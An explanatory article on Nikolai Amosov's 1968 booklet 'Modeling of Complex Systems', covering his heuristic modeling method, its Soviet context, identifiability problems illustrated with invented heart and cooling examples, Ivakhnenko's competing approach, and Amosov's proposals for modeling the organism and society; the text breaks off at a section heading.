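# Nikolai Amosov's "Modeling of Complex Systems" (1968) and the method of heuristic modeling

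## What is the book, and what did Amosov mean by a complex system?

*Modeling of Complex Systems* (*Моделирование сложных систем*, 1968) is an 88-page popular-science booklet by Nikolai Amosov (1913–2002), a heart surgeon in Kyiv who also headed a department of biological cybernetics. Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines, organisms and societies. Amosov discusses the systems that science knows least exactly, from the living cell to human society, and how to model them on computers. His main proposal is heuristic modeling, in which specialists assign values to quantities that nobody has yet measured, then correct those values against the real system. This method depends on a general theory of such systems, which takes up the first half of the booklet.

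The Kyiv publisher Naukova Dumka sent the booklet to press on 5 February 1968, with a print run of 20,000 copies priced at 15 kopecks each. Amosov wrote it for a wide readership and warned that it probably contained mistakes because the subject was so broad and the text so short. The booklet has no bibliography, and he supports most of its claims with examples.

Amosov trained as a mechanic and ran a shift at a power station in Arkhangelsk before he took a medical degree in 1939. In 1940 he also earned an engineering diploma, for which he designed a large aeroplane with a steam turbine. In *Энциклопедия Амосова* ("Amosov's Encyclopedia", 2002) he recalls seeing a heart operation with a heart-lung machine in Mexico in 1957. He could not buy one, so he designed his own and a factory built it. In 1958 he set up a laboratory to rehearse operations with it. Engineers and mathematicians joined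 to study the physiology of the heart, and the Institute of Cybernetics in Kyiv, under the mathematician Viktor Glushkov, created a department of biocybernetics for the work. Amosov headed a department at the institute from 1960 to 1988, according to UkrINTEI, a Ukrainian scientific information institute. According to the *Encyclopedia of Ukraine* article "Amosov, Nikolai" (1984), he was a founder of the Ukrainian school of biological, medical and psychological cybernetics.

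### The 1965 monograph and its reception

The booklet grew out of a longer work, Amosov's 1965 monograph *Modeling of Thinking and of the Mind*, which presented a hypothesis he had formulated in 1964 about how the human brain processes information. According to *The "Bible" of the Biocybernetics Department*, a history of his department, he wanted to simulate the whole brain of a human being living in society, rather than memory or perception alone. His researchers used the monograph as their "bible" for a couple of decades. Spartan Books in New York published an English translation, *Modeling of Thinking and the Mind*, in 1967, a year before the booklet. The booklet treats the human brain as one case in a series that runs from the cell to society.

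Amosov could hardly have published such work in the early 1950s. The Soviet *Short Philosophical Dictionary* of 1954 still defined cybernetics as a reactionary pseudoscience from the United States. Official policy changed after Stalin's death, and in 1961 the 22nd Party Congress decided to make cybernetics a tool of state management, as the CIA recounted in *Major Developments in the Sovbloc Cybernetics Programs in 1965* (1966). By September 1965 the Ukrainian Academy of Sciences was planning a large "cybernetics center" around Glushkov's institute that would include a biocybernetics department.

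Whether a mechanical theory of the mind was acceptable depended more on the philosophical climate than on state support for computing. In June 1962 about a thousand specialists met in Moscow to discuss the philosophy of cybernetics, and they argued most keenly over whether a machine can think. The CIA described the meeting in *Artificial-Intelligence Research in the USSR* (1964) and concluded that dialectical materialism, the official philosophy, was no longer holding such research back.

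The departmental history gives a more local explanation. It says Soviet scientists gave the monograph a "weakly aggressive" reception because its likely opponents had lost strength. Physiologists loyal to Ivan Pavlov's theory of conditioned reflexes had just fared worse in a long public dispute, and psychologists had begun to treat mental processes as information processing. According to the history, officials would have rejected the book five or ten years earlier. Amosov's seat in the Supreme Soviet, the Soviet parliament, apparently helped too. He never joined the Party, and he said he took the seat because he was afraid to insist on refusing it. The history is sympathetic to Amosov, but the CIA, working mainly from open Soviet literature, reached the same view of the general climate.

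### Why medicine, teaching and government fall short

Amosov begins the booklet with three problems that keep people from being happy: disease, the upbringing of children, and social relations. He attributes all three to people not knowing how to control complex systems such as the body and the mind. Doctors cure only the simpler illnesses, teaching remains a matter of trial and experience, and wars continue. He argues that controlling a thing requires knowing it, and he takes his standard of knowledge from engineering, where people fully control a machine when they can build it from scratch. Nobody knew an organism that well, and physicians still disputed whether disease begins in the nervous system, the hormones, viruses or heredity.

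He attributes this ignorance to the systems being too complex for the human mind. If he is right, unaided minds will never fully understand them, however long they study, but a machine that can hold a larger model may. He is therefore interested in computers as "modeling installations" that extend the brain.

The diagnosis is plausible for physiology, where many organs act on one another at once and no physician can follow all the effects. It is less plausible for war, because people may fight over conflicting interests even when each side understands the other well. Later in the booklet, Amosov also blames the ignorance on biologists running their experiments too loosely to obtain usable numbers, a problem that more computing power would not fix.

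### System, element, program and model

Amosov defines a system as a number of elements, alike or different, whose links give the whole a function of its own. A complex system has more elements and more varied relations between them. He sets no threshold and treats all these terms as conventions. In practice he reserves the name "complex" for systems whose exact structure nobody can yet picture. These are systems "of the living type", namely cells, organisms, people and societies. An aircraft engine with thousands of parts would not qualify, because its engineers have drawings that show its exact structure.

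Complexity therefore depends partly on the state of knowledge, which makes the opening argument somewhat circular. If "complex" means "not yet pictured", people know complex systems badly by definition. The argument tells us something only if the number of elements and relations really exceeds what a mind can handle, and Amosov never estimates either quantity.

An *element* is a part whose inner structure the modeler ignores. The cell is the element of the organism and the person is the element of society, although each is itself a complex system. The modeler treats an element as a "black box" that receives influences along some links and passes influences on along others. A part is an element only in relation to a model, and Amosov remarks that even physicists have not found the truly final elements.

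Although *structure* suggests a material construction and *function* a change of energy, Amosov includes changes in both matter and energy, over time and space, in function. A nerve impulse is a change of electrical potential, but ions also move. A worker transfers mechanical energy to objects, and the result is a new thing. A *program* is the order in which these changes happen. The system's structure contains the program, and certain outside influences start it. Amosov's examples are the sequence of movements in a job of work and the passage of impulses along a reflex arc, so the term covers more than computer code.

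Amosov thought complex systems arose from chance encounters between simpler systems that already had their own programs. The programs of the parts often conflict. For example, every cell tends to multiply, but the body's regulating systems suppress that tendency for the sake of the organism.

A *model* is a system whose structure and function reflect those of another system, always with some simplification and usually some distortion. *Information* is knowledge about a system in the form of a model. A photograph reflects one structure by another. An electrocardiogram on paper reflects a function, the heart's changing electrical potential, by a structure, while the same trace on an oscilloscope screen reflects that function by another function. Amosov is most interested in the working model, such as a computer program that contains both the scheme of a system and the changing behavior of its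 elements.

### Could a program survive a change of material?

Complex systems obey the laws of physics and chemistry, as simple ones do, but Amosov holds that information processing determines their activity to a greater extent. In his example, one person speaks an order and another carries out a complicated series of movements, which may even end in self-destruction. The sequence of the air vibrations, rather than their energy, triggers this response. The sequence has no physical nature of its own, although nobody could detect it without physical processes.

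He infers from this that one could in principle keep the program of a complex system and replace the physical processes that carry it out. On this view, life is a set of programs that happens to run in systems made mainly of proteins. He thinks engineers could quite conceivably build artificial systems with the same programs of movement, growth, response to stimuli and adaptation.

Others had already discussed the idea. According to the CIA, the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov argued at the 1962 Moscow conference that different elements could reproduce the essential traits of a system if organized in the right way. He was willing to call a sufficiently complete model of a living being alive. Other participants replied that consciousness contains a subjective element, which comes from labor and social relations.

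Amosov draws more from the example of the spoken order than it supports. The example shows that the form of a signal can matter more than its energy, but not that everything in the listener's response would survive a change of material, since speed, fatigue and growth depend on what a body is made of. Amosov concedes something similar later, when he notes that the parts of a mechanical or electronic model have their own inertia, friction or induction. Still, a modeler who wants to reproduce only certain functions can rely on the weaker claim that those functions can run in another material accurately enough for the purpose.

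### Recognition by levels

If knowledge consists of models, a system needs some way to form them from what reaches its senses. Amosov illustrates the process with a small network on three levels. The first level consists of receptors *a* to *h*, each either active (1) or at rest (0). The second consists of models *A* to *H*, each with links to particular receptors, and the third of still more general models with Greek letters. Recognition then takes three steps:

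1. An outside object excites receptors *a*, *b*, *d* and *f*, which together hold a first image in temporary memory.
2. The excitation passes along the links to the second level. Model *A* corresponds to *a* and *b*, which leaves *d* and *f* to model *B*, and both models become active.
3. *A* and *B* excite a single model, *α*, on the third level. That one model now represents the whole image.

The permanent memory of this network consists of its links. A computer could do the same job by looking up stored tables.

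A second network, with one receptor and a clock, detects order in time. Each model on the second level collects three successive states of the receptor and becomes active if they match its pattern. A model on the third level responds to two such triplets in a row, for example 101 followed by 110. Amosov calls the spatial patterns "letters" and the sequences "words". He explains foresight with this arrangement. Once an animal has met a word many times, the first syllables are enough to excite the model of the whole word, and the animal can act before the event is complete.

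Higher models have a wider meaning and save memory. Model *A* covers two receptors and *α* covers four, and a memory that keeps *α* need not keep the entire picture. But approximate matching loses information. In the rigid network, one can still work backwards from *α* to *A* and *B* and then to the four receptors. In living systems, Amosov says, one higher model corresponds to many similar patterns below it. If five second-level patterns all excite the same third-level model, nobody can tell from that model which of the five occurred. When the five are equally likely, the loss is log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits.

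Separate models of "qualities", such as the strength and speed of a stimulus, recover part of what is lost, much as tone of voice adds to the meaning of a sentence. The stored patterns also change over time and with the state of the system, so two observers can draw different meanings from the same data. Amosov concludes that the fullest knowledge keeps both the first picture and the higher meanings.

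Amosov calls this approximate processing by levels the only possible way to know complex systems, because no memory could hold everything in detail. This means that some compression is necessary, but not that it must be by levels. Levels also do not save memory automatically. Amosov himself points out that higher levels contain more possible models: eight receptors form 28 pairs, and 28 pairs form 378 pairs of pairs. A system saves memory only if it stores a small share of these combinations. His account of the cerebral cortex partly addresses this problem, since a higher model forms there only after a situation has recurred many times.

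### Knowing, acting and feeling

Amosov next proposes one general scheme for all complex systems, with three subsystems. One takes in and processes information about the outside world ("knowing"). Another acts on the outside world ("acting"). The third is the inner sphere, the system's "body" and the organs that control it. He labels it "feelings" because in animals feelings reflect the body's state and needs. The three work together to choose an action. An image is linked to several possible movements, and the feelings of the moment determine which one occurs by making it easier to excite than the others.

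The scheme fits animals best, and Amosov applies it more loosely to the other cases. In a society, troops and diplomats serve as the "receptors" and "effectors" that deal with other states. He describes the cell differently, as having three levels: the working chemical reactions, the RNA that directs protein synthesis, and the DNA that holds the long-term program. He does not explain how these levels correspond to knowing, acting and feeling, so his claim that every complex system has the three subsystems remains undeveloped for the cell, the lowest stage.

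### From cell to society

Amosov ranks systems in classes by the new quality each class adds. The first three classes are real, and the fourth, which consists of machines, is hypothetical.

| Class | Structure | Code for information | New quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell | Rigid, made of proteins and other complex molecules | Chemical | Variability through mutation |
| Complex organism with a cerebral cortex | Rigid, made of cells | Chemical, with nerve impulses added; movements as the outward code | Limited self-organization through conditioned links in the cortex |
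| Human society | Flexible, made of people, models and things | Models and things | Greater self-organization through creativity and the making of things |

Single-celled species survive mainly by rapid reproduction and selection among variants. An animal with a cortex can form new links during its life and change its behavior accordingly. People can also invent objects and new kinds of relations, which spread to others and change the structure of society. Amosov thinks this last step became possible because training can make the human cortex strong enough to suppress instinct, so a person will act for society against a biological need.

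Amosov uses two tests to decide when a group has become a new system. The first is whether its elements can no longer live and reproduce outside it, and the second is whether it has programs unlike those of its elements. He counts a factory with division of labor as a system, but not a workshop where each craftsman makes a whole article. The two tests can conflict. The factory passes the second but fails the first, because its workers can live and raise children without it. The second test is more useful to a modeler, who needs to know whether the links between the parts produce something that the parts alone do not.

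A beehive passes both tests, even though no fixed physical links hold the bees together. Human society passes them only to a degree. It became a system with the division of labor and power and the accumulation of things, and it becomes more of one as the ties between people strengthen. In Amosov's view, humanity as a whole is not yet a system. Only states come close, because their internal political, ideological and economic links are stronger than their links with one another.

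## How does heuristic modeling work, and how does it differ from mathematical modeling?

Amosov holds that knowledge consists of models, so the kinds of model scientists can make limit what they can know. He compares the older kinds with the computer model and finds that each older kind fails on complex systems for a different reason.

Words can describe almost anything, including fine shades of perception. But each reader must turn a verbal description into a model in their own brain, and these models differ somewhat. A text also describes things one at a time, so it cannot show changes in several parts of a system at once. Drawings preserve the true arrangement of the parts but are just as static. A film can show movement, but only in the one sequence its makers fixed beforehand.

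Mathematical models, by which Amosov means formulas and numbers, are the most exact, but they can express only fairly simple systems. In biology, psychology and sociology, they cover only isolated relations. He suggests this may be why those sciences are full of theories that nobody can reconcile. Physical models, such as a scaled-down mechanism or an electronic circuit that imitates the heart and vessels, run by themselves, but an organism's parts are too varied to reproduce easily this way.

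Electronics had recently made working models easier to build. In an analog machine, each part of the system has its own circuit element, and all the elements act at once, as the parts do in the original system, but engineers struggle to find elements that behave correctly. A digital machine accepts any relation that a programmer can specify, but it has to process simultaneous events one after another, so computing time limits the size of the model. According to Amosov, nobody had yet built a complex model on a digital machine. He still considered the working model a decisive advance because it can run without a human brain to interpret it.

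Amosov also expected heuristic modeling to change how scientists work together. A physiologist who studied one organ used to publish a description, and only a scientist of genius could combine the separate descriptions mentally. If each specialist writes a program, the programs can run as one large model. Amosov says that such a model could be "smarter" than all its makers together, meaning that it may reveal effects none of them could work out mentally. This is plausible because known relations can have unexpected consequences when combined. But the model would still contain no facts that its makers lacked, and Amosov says later that models only process the information that research supplies.

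### The network method

For tasks where time is not a factor, such as diagnosis or machine translation, Amosov accepts a program that passes information through a series of processing blocks. For a system whose parts keep changing together, he recommends a *network model*, in which elements are connected by direct and feedback links. He objects to the common name "neural network" for such models, whose elements can be organs or people.

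The modeler first decides what the model is for, because the purpose determines the time scale and the starting level. A model of acute illness must follow changes over minutes and hours, while a model of physical training covers months. The modeler should start at the level where the main regularities of the process lie. For a faulty heart valve, the modeler can begin with whole organs and lose little by ignoring molecules. For cancer this would be pointless, in Amosov's view, because the fault lies in the molecular programs of cell division. Statistical correction factors can sometimes replace the omitted levels, provided that the modeler estimates how strongly those levels influence the process.

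The modeler next draws a diagram of the elements and links that the hypothesis requires. The heart, for example, can be a single element, or several if the purpose calls for separate chambers and coronary vessels. The modeler then lists each element's inputs and outputs. Specialists usually know these already, but only in a form such as "the first factor increases the second function". The list is normally too long, so the modeler keeps the variables that are essential to the purpose and sets aside the rest, along with any that nobody can quantify. Excluding variables because they can't be quantified is risky, since a variable can be both important and hard to measure. Amosov acknowledges that the modeler sometimes has to return to the discarded variables.

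Each element then needs a *characteristic*, the quantitative relation between its inputs and outputs. A static characteristic gives the output the element reaches under constant inputs and is written as algebraic equations. A dynamic characteristic includes how the output changes over time and is written as differential equations. To measure a characteristic, experimenters vary the essential inputs, hold the others steady and repeat the trial. If the same inputs keep producing the same output, Amosov concludes that the experimenters have included every essential input. This is slightly too strong, because they would miss an influence that happened to stay constant in all the trials. He expects characteristics to be repeatable only within an organ's normal range, so a model of illness needs separate ones for overload.

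With the characteristics in place, the modeler looks for steady states. If *A* is a constant outside influence and *y*₁ to *y*ₙ are the outputs of the elements, a steady state is a set of values that satisfies every equation of this form at once:

*y*ᵢ = *f*ᵢ(*y*₁, …, *y*ₙ, *A*)

Amosov's sample diagram has 15 such outputs. The computer starts from trial values and checks whether each output matches what its element's inputs should produce. If the values never balance, the modeler revises the diagram or the characteristics and searches for a missing factor. The values don't need to balance exactly, because living systems constantly oscillate.

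Finally, the modeler calculates how the system changes. The modeler starts from a steady state, alters an outside influence, and computes the outputs in short time steps, assuming that conditions stay constant within each step. Amosov recommends steps no longer than the delay in the elements' responses, because longer ones would miss some of the feedback. Because nobody has the differential equations for a complex model, the modeler cannot solve them exactly.

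### Assigning the missing quantities

The lack of equations was a problem for the whole method. Physiologists and psychologists had gathered many facts and theories, but these were qualitative and mostly contradictory. Amosov thought it would take decades to obtain usable characteristics, because scientists would have to repeat the experimental work on cells, organs and people with better equipment.

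Amosov lists other obstacles. Existing methods could not directly show the fine molecular structure of living things. A model with several thousand elements would take so long to compute that its results would lose their value. Nobody had worked out how to turn verbal knowledge into structural models, and the specialists who studied complex systems knew too little mathematics and cybernetics.

*Heuristic modeling* is Amosov's way to start modeling a system when measurements are missing. Specialists already have a qualitative hypothesis about how their system works. They express it as a network diagram and assign approximate characteristics from experience, intuition and whatever scattered data exist. They then run the model, compare its behavior with that of the original system, and correct the characteristics to bring the two closer. Amosov calls the result a modern form of hypothesis. He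 wanted such models of the body and of society, and he defined artificial intellect as another model of this kind.

Heuristic modeling uses equations and a computer, as ordinary mathematical modeling does, but a specialist assigns the characteristics instead of taking them from measurements. A measured characteristic has experimental support before it enters the model, so if the model fails to balance, the modeler cannot simply alter the curve and has to look for a missing link. An assigned characteristic rests on the specialist's judgment until the whole model runs. Amosov remarks that heuristic models are easy to correct. This makes the method quick, but agreement with the original system is then weaker evidence for the model, because the modeler adjusted the model to produce it.

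### A heart and its regulator

The following example is an illustration and does not come from Amosov. A model has two elements, a heart and a regulator. *Q* is the heart's output in liters per minute, *D* is the output that the body demands, and *R* is the strength of the regulator's signal to the heart. The specialists assign these characteristics:

*Q* = 5 + 2*R*

*R* = 0.5(*D* − *Q*), acting one step late

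At rest *D* is 5, so *Q* is 5 and *R* is 0. The modeler then raises *D* to 9, as if the person had begun to exercise. The shortfall of 4 produces a signal of 2, which raises *Q* to 9. This removes the shortfall and the signal, so *Q* drops back to 5. *Q* then keeps alternating between 5 and 9. The static equations balance at *Q* = 7 and *R* = 1, so a modeler who checked only the steady states would miss the fault.

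Suppose that the real heart settles down after a few shrinking swings. The modeler halves the regulator's gain from 0.5 to 0.25, and the output becomes 5, 7, 6, 6.5, 6.25 and so on, settling near 6.33. If this matches the real heart, the correction seems to have succeeded. But halving the heart's response to the signal, from 2 to 1, gives exactly the same series. Writing *a* for the heart's response and *b* for the regulator's gain shows why:

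next *Q* = 5 + *ab*(*D* − *Q*)

Only the product *ab* affects the output, and both corrections reduce it from 1 to 0.5. Therefore no record of *Q* can distinguish them, regardless of its length or the demand.

| Correction | Heart | Regulator | Final *Q* | Final *R* | Final *Q* if a drug adds 1 to *R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker regulator | *Q* = 5 + 2*R* | *R* = 0.25(*D* − *Q*) | 6.33 | 0.67 | 7.67 |
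| Weaker heart response | *Q* = 5 + *R* | *R* = 0.5(*D* − *Q*) | 6.33 | 1.33 | 7.00 |

Measuring *R* would show which model is right, as long as *R* has its own unit, such as the rate of impulses in a nerve. Otherwise the two are the same model with the signal on different scales. A doctor who relied on the wrong model would misjudge the dose of a drug, because strengthening the signal by one unit would raise the output by 1.33 liters in the first model and by only 0.67 in the second.

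Modelers now treat this as a problem of *structural identifiability*. Preston, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025), in *Think before you fit*, define it as whether unlimited, noise-free data would determine a model's parameters. Additional kinds of measurement can solve the problem, but more data of the same kind cannot, as Alsammani (2026) explains in *A Tutorial on Symbolic Structural Identifiability Analysis of ODE Models in Julia*.

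Amosov's specialists face a wider version of the identifiability problem, because they assign whole curves as well as single numbers. *Structural functional identifiability and model discovery in differential equation models* (2026) examines a model with two interacting variables, only one of which is observable. It proves that a modeler can replace both functions that describe the interaction, and rescale the hidden variable to match, without changing the observable variable's behavior.

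Models of the real circulation may have a similar problem. In *Monitoring variability in parameter estimates for lumped parameter models*, the estimates of blood volume and venous compliance (how easily the veins stretch) varied widely, possibly because more blood raises the pressure and stretchier veins lower it, so errors in the two estimates can cancel out.

Preston and colleagues also recommend prior knowledge as a remedy, and Amosov's specialists have some. A physiologist who knew from other work how strongly the heart responds to its nerves could fix *a* and then calculate *b*. But the choice between the two corrections would then depend on the physiologist's knowledge, and the comparison with the original would not confirm it.

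Oleksiy Ivakhnenko, a control engineer at the same Kyiv institute, made a similar objection in print. Ivakhnenko (1975), in *Долгосрочное прогнозирование и управление сложными системами* ("Long-Term Forecasting and Control of Complex Systems"), groups Amosov's heuristic modeling with the "dynamic modeling" of Jay Forrester, an American who simulated world population and resources. He reports that Soviet critics considered such methods subjective and unable to correct the modeler's mistakes. Two scientists with different ideas about a system's elements often produce equally accurate models, which he calls a "multiplicity of models". He also acknowledges that the approach has a main advantage in showing how a whole system would behave under different assumptions about its parts.

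Amosov's partial answer is that a heuristic model can give experiments a new direction and save unnecessary work. In the heart example, comparing the two rival models would show an experimenter that *R* should be measured first. But somebody has to build both models, and Amosov's procedure has no step for this, since the specialists correct a single model until it fits. He even counts it as an advantage that they can do so without laborious experiments on the characteristics, although in this example only such an experiment can decide between the two models.

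Amosov is more careful in his conclusion, where he wants specialists to correct the assigned values using new experiments as well as comparison with the original. He also warns people to treat the results with caution as long as the characteristics are rough and the structure reflects a subjective approach.

### Ivakhnenko's alternative: letting the data choose

Ivakhnenko wanted a computer to choose the model, and his *Polynomial Theory of Complex Systems* (1971) gives his starting point as "I know that I know nothing". According to Stepashko's *Formation and Development of Self-Organizing Intelligent Technologies of Inductive Modeling* (2018), Ivakhnenko published his method in 1968, the same year as Amosov's booklet. He called the approach *heuristic self-organization*, and its main technique is the Group Method of Data Handling. The heuristic part of Amosov's method is the specialists'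 judgment about the elements, while in Ivakhnenko's it is the criterion by which the computer selects among models it has generated.

The computer works on two separate sets of observations, one for training and one for testing. It takes the input variables two at a time and fits a small formula to the training set for each pair, usually a quadratic with six coefficients. It then measures the error of each formula on the testing set and keeps the best ones. Their outputs become the inputs of the next layer, where the computer pairs them again, so the complete formula becomes more complex with every layer. The process stops when the testing error begins to rise. If *A* is the training set and *B* the testing set, the computer looks for the smallest value of

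‖*y*_B − *X*_B *θ*_A‖²

This is the squared error on *B* of a model whose coefficients *θ*_A are fitted to *A* alone. The error is measured on separate data because a sufficiently complex formula can fit every training point exactly and still forecast badly.

Ivakhnenko applied the method to British economic data from 1954 to 1968. He selected 14 input variables, which form 91 pairs, but had only 13 usable data points, and he used ten for training and three for testing. The testing error was lowest in the sixth layer, at 2.71 percent, with a polynomial of degree 64. The model forecast 0.698 for an index of "industry occupation" in 1969, and the true value was 0.691.

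This success is less impressive than it looks, because the complex polynomial made the forecast slightly worse. The forecast combined a simple cubic trend, which gave 0.686, with a correction from the polynomial. The trend alone missed the true value by 0.005, and the corrected forecast missed it by 0.007. Three testing points are also very few for choosing among 91 formulas in each layer, since some formulas will match three points by luck.

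The method also relies on human judgment. Ivakhnenko admitted in 1975 that people still had to choose the selection criterion and list the variables, although he also promised objective, indisputable forecasts.

In the heart example, his method would avoid the choice between the two corrections. From varied records of *D* and *Q* alone, the computer could find the relation

next *Q* = 5 + 0.5(*D* − *Q*)

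This formula forecasts the output correctly, but because it does not contain *R*, it cannot predict the effect of a drug that acts on the regulator. Ivakhnenko himself distinguishes the model that forecasts best from the "physical" model, which reflects causes. Amosov needed a physical model because a doctor treats particular organs and has to know what each one contributes.

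## What did he propose for the organism and for society?

Amosov wanted models mainly so that people could control systems, by which he meant acting on them to move them from one state to another. A controller, such as a doctor, a government or a machine, needs models of the system's present state, the state it should reach, and the controller's possible actions and their effects. It also needs some way to observe the system.

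Engineers can supply all of this for a machine. For an organism or a society, knowledge of the present state is rough, observation is poor, and nobody knows exactly how the system will respond. Often the goal is vague too. Amosov adds that the controller is still less complex than the object it controls, so it cannot contain a very exact model of that object.

Amosov still thought control was possible, because doctors cure patients and teachers educate children. Complex systems regulate themselves, so a roughly correct action is often enough. The controller can also watch the result and change or cancel an action that fails. But a gravely ill patient, whose own regulation is failing, cannot make up for a doctor's errors. According to Amosov, medicine proves powerless in such cases, and he most wanted better models for them.

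### Too little feedback, or too much

A controller without feedback carries out its plan regardless of the real effect. A controller that reacts too strongly to each mismatch between plan and result keeps changing plans or gives up. Amosov recommends keeping to a plan until the mismatch exceeds a certain threshold, with alternatives ready, but he gives no rule for setting the threshold. The speed of the object's response also matters, because a controller that judges an action before its effect appears may correct an error that does not exist.

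He expects the worst results from a controller that combines a crude model and weak feedback with great determination. He also warns that a complex system can reach a new state by many routes, so nobody should claim that the chosen route is the only possible one. The warning applies to medicine, but Soviet readers in 1968 could easily have read it as political.

Control is especially hard when the controller is part of the system. Cells and organisms have inborn programs of control, but Amosov finds none in the psyche or in society. People who train their own character may change the ideals that guided the training. Citizens judge the present differently depending on their position, imagine different futures and struggle for power. Both the plans and the people carrying them out change in the process.

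Favored ideas also grow stronger with use. If feedback is weak, they can distort the controller's whole picture of the present and future, which in a person ends in mental illness. Amosov hoped that machines would at least avoid this distortion, although their models would also be limited and subjective. He then doubted that they would, because a complex model has to learn and so alters its own programs. But he thought people could regulate the learning.

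### Organs for circulation, molecules for cancer

For medicine, Amosov proposed a model of the body's "inner sphere". The heart, liver, lungs and vessels are its working elements, and the nervous and endocrine systems regulate them. He judges the accuracy of such a model by whether it helps someone control the real system, so a primitive model is enough for a limited task.

Amosov would model the circulation from organs because pressure and blood flow depend on how the organs affect one another, and doctors can act on those organs with drugs, valves or pumps. The molecules matter mainly through their effect on each organ's characteristic. Engineers likewise use the mass of a machine part and ignore its molecules, although Amosov notes that a steel machine and a flexible plastic one need different calculations.

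A model of cancer at the level of organs could show the damage but not its molecular cause, so a doctor could not use it to find a treatment for the disease itself. Amosov accepts that his method could not yet help explain cancer, because nobody could build a molecular model of a cell. Specialists can guess missing quantities only when they know enough about the structure to draw a diagram.

Severe illness makes even individual organs harder to model, because an overloaded organ stops responding in a repeatable way. The characteristics are therefore least reliable for the patients who most need accurate control. A model based on earlier measurements could mislead the doctor, so someone would have to keep correcting it during treatment.

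### Cooling a patient, one step at a time

Amosov's most detailed example of such correction is the use of a heart-lung machine to cool a patient before a complicated operation. In his 2002 *Encyclopedia*, he recalls that his team tested the machine on dogs and first tried it on a patient in late 1958, after the patient's heart had stopped during an ordinary operation. The patient died. After another year of experiments, the team successfully operated on a boy with tetralogy of Fallot, a severe heart defect present from birth.

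The operators can change the machine's output, the temperature, the gas mixture, the volume of blood and the doses of some drugs. They cannot fully predict how the body will react, so Amosov rejects a fixed schedule and proposes a repeating cycle:

1. Try the next change on the model.
2. Apply it to the patient.
3. Measure the response and correct the model to match.
4. Use the corrected model to choose the following change.

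A simple example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose that in each ten-minute step the patient's temperature *T* moves a fraction *k* of the way toward the temperature *B* of the incoming blood:

next *T* = *T* − *k*(*T* − *B*)

The team begins with an assumed *k* of 0.3. To cool the patient from 37 °C to 34 °C, it sets the blood to 27 °C, but the patient reaches only 35 °C, so the real *k* is 0.2. The team corrects the model, then aims for 33 °C and sets the blood to 25 °C, which brings the patient to the target. With the uncorrected model, it would have set the blood to 28.3 °C and left the patient at about 33.7 °C.

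The model has to be accurate for only one step at a time, which is much easier than predicting the whole operation. But the correction does not explain why the patient cooled slowly. Either narrowed blood vessels or a weak flow from the pump could lower *k*. This is the problem of equally good fits again, and it would matter once the team considered a drug to widen the vessels.

Cooling also suits Amosov's method because the surgeons agree on the goal, their instruments show the result within minutes, and the controller is outside the patient.

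The department's later work on the organism covered the regulating systems, from blood chemistry through hormones and nerves to the cerebral cortex. The organism was one of five research areas, and the others were reason and artificial intellect, personality, society and global problems. Amosov says his staff made computer models in all five, and he counts five monographs and about 20 dissertations, six of them for the higher doctorate. These figures don't show whether any of the models improved a patient's treatment.

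At least one part of the physiological work was used elsewhere. Yu. V. Solodyannikov led the development of a circulation model for Soviet research on an artificial heart. According to Physiological Avatar's *Mathematical model*, an undated description of the software developed from that model, the developers added an approach from "Amosov's School" in the 1990s that describes how the body regulates the force of the heart's contractions.

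### Typical people as the elements of society

Amosov proposes modeling society as a network whose elements are "generalized" people, each representing a social group. An element's characteristic would show how physical, economic and moral influences change that group's behavior. The network would also include organizations and the things people make. In a sample diagram, three organizations, each with bosses, administrators and workers, exchange goods and information, both spoken and written. A full model could represent classes, ideology, political relations and conflicts between nations.

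Amosov uses people as the elements of his model because he expects a model built from society's large structures, without psychology, to make detailed predictions that disagree with the real society. Such a model can be presented as absolute truth as long as it stays qualitative. Correction factors would sometimes help, but in other cases the modeler would have to go down a level and model people's psychology. Amosov does not name Marxism, but the criticism fits any theory that explains society through classes and production alone.

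He admitted that nobody could yet build a detailed working model of this kind, because the characteristics of people were unknown and computers were too weak. He thought both obstacles could be overcome. But measuring a characteristic his way takes repeated trials under controlled conditions, which physiologists can often run on an organ but nobody can run on a social class.

### Glushkov's plan for the economy

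Amosov compares the control of the heart-lung machine with Viktor Glushkov's proposal for running the Soviet economy. In this proposal, a computer model would produce an optimal plan at several levels of detail. Planners would then receive regular reports on the plan's fulfillment and correct it to keep chosen criteria, such as supplies to the population, within set limits.

The state never carried out the project, later known as OGAS. *Кибернетика и демократическое управление экономикой* ("Cybernetics and Democratic Management of the Economy", 2017), by Glushkova, Zhabin and colleagues, covers its history and the reasons it failed. Kassel (1971), in *Soviet Cybernetics Research*, a study for the RAND Corporation, reported that unified automated management of the whole economy had apparently failed, "at least for the present". Automation at individual plants had succeeded, although it reached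 some industries far more than others.

Kassel's study examined two other Soviet institutes in detail and left Glushkov's institute for later work, so it is not a test of Glushkov's plan. The contrast between plant control and national planning is consistent with Amosov's theory of control, however. A plant has measurable outputs and a fairly definite goal, and its engineers can quickly see whether a change works. A national planning system depends on reports from people whose work it judges, and they have reasons to report good results.

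### Could a computer choose the best society?

Amosov's most ambitious proposal was to use models to choose between social systems. He would first choose criteria for a good society, then build heuristic models of the rival systems and calculate how each would behave under different conditions. Specialists would recommend the best system, and if the evidence was convincing, the country would rebuild itself to match. The modelers would simulate the transition beforehand and keep correcting the model during it.

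He suggests three criteria: the greatest happiness of the citizens, stability (lasting well-being), and the capacity for progress. He concedes that "happiness" is vague and wants psychologists and physiologists to define it through research. They would measure how outside influences affect a person's work, rest, laziness and satisfaction of needs. Happiness would be the total of the pleasant and unpleasant feelings that result.

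Amosov does not explain how to add the happiness of different people. The following invented scores show why this matters. Two social groups of equal size live under system X or system Y:

| System | Group 1 | Group 2 | Total | Total if group 2's points count double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 8 | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| Y | 4 | 5 | 9 | 14 |

X has the higher total, but Y is better for whichever group is worse off. Y would also have the higher total if one point for group 2 represented twice as much happiness as one point for group 1. Observing people's choices cannot establish how much happiness a point represents for each group, because choices show what each person prefers but give no common unit for comparing happiness between people. A modeler would have to assume such a unit, and that assumption could determine which society ranks higher.

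Upbringing makes the measurement even harder. Amosov wants the characteristics of people to include the morals their society has taught them and the possibilities of education. A society could then score well by teaching its citizens to want little. The modeler would have to either decide whether this counts as success or judge every system by the feelings of people raised in only one.

He also does not say who should choose the criteria. He offers his three as a personal opinion and accepts that a single country may need others. He writes that people's judgments of society depend on their position in it, and that some governments provide only for their rulers' pleasure. Specialists who chose the criteria would have the same limits. A model could still help them by showing that two goals conflict or that a policy defeats its own purpose, but its calculations could not determine how much stability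 to give up for more progress.

### Invention and long-range forecasts

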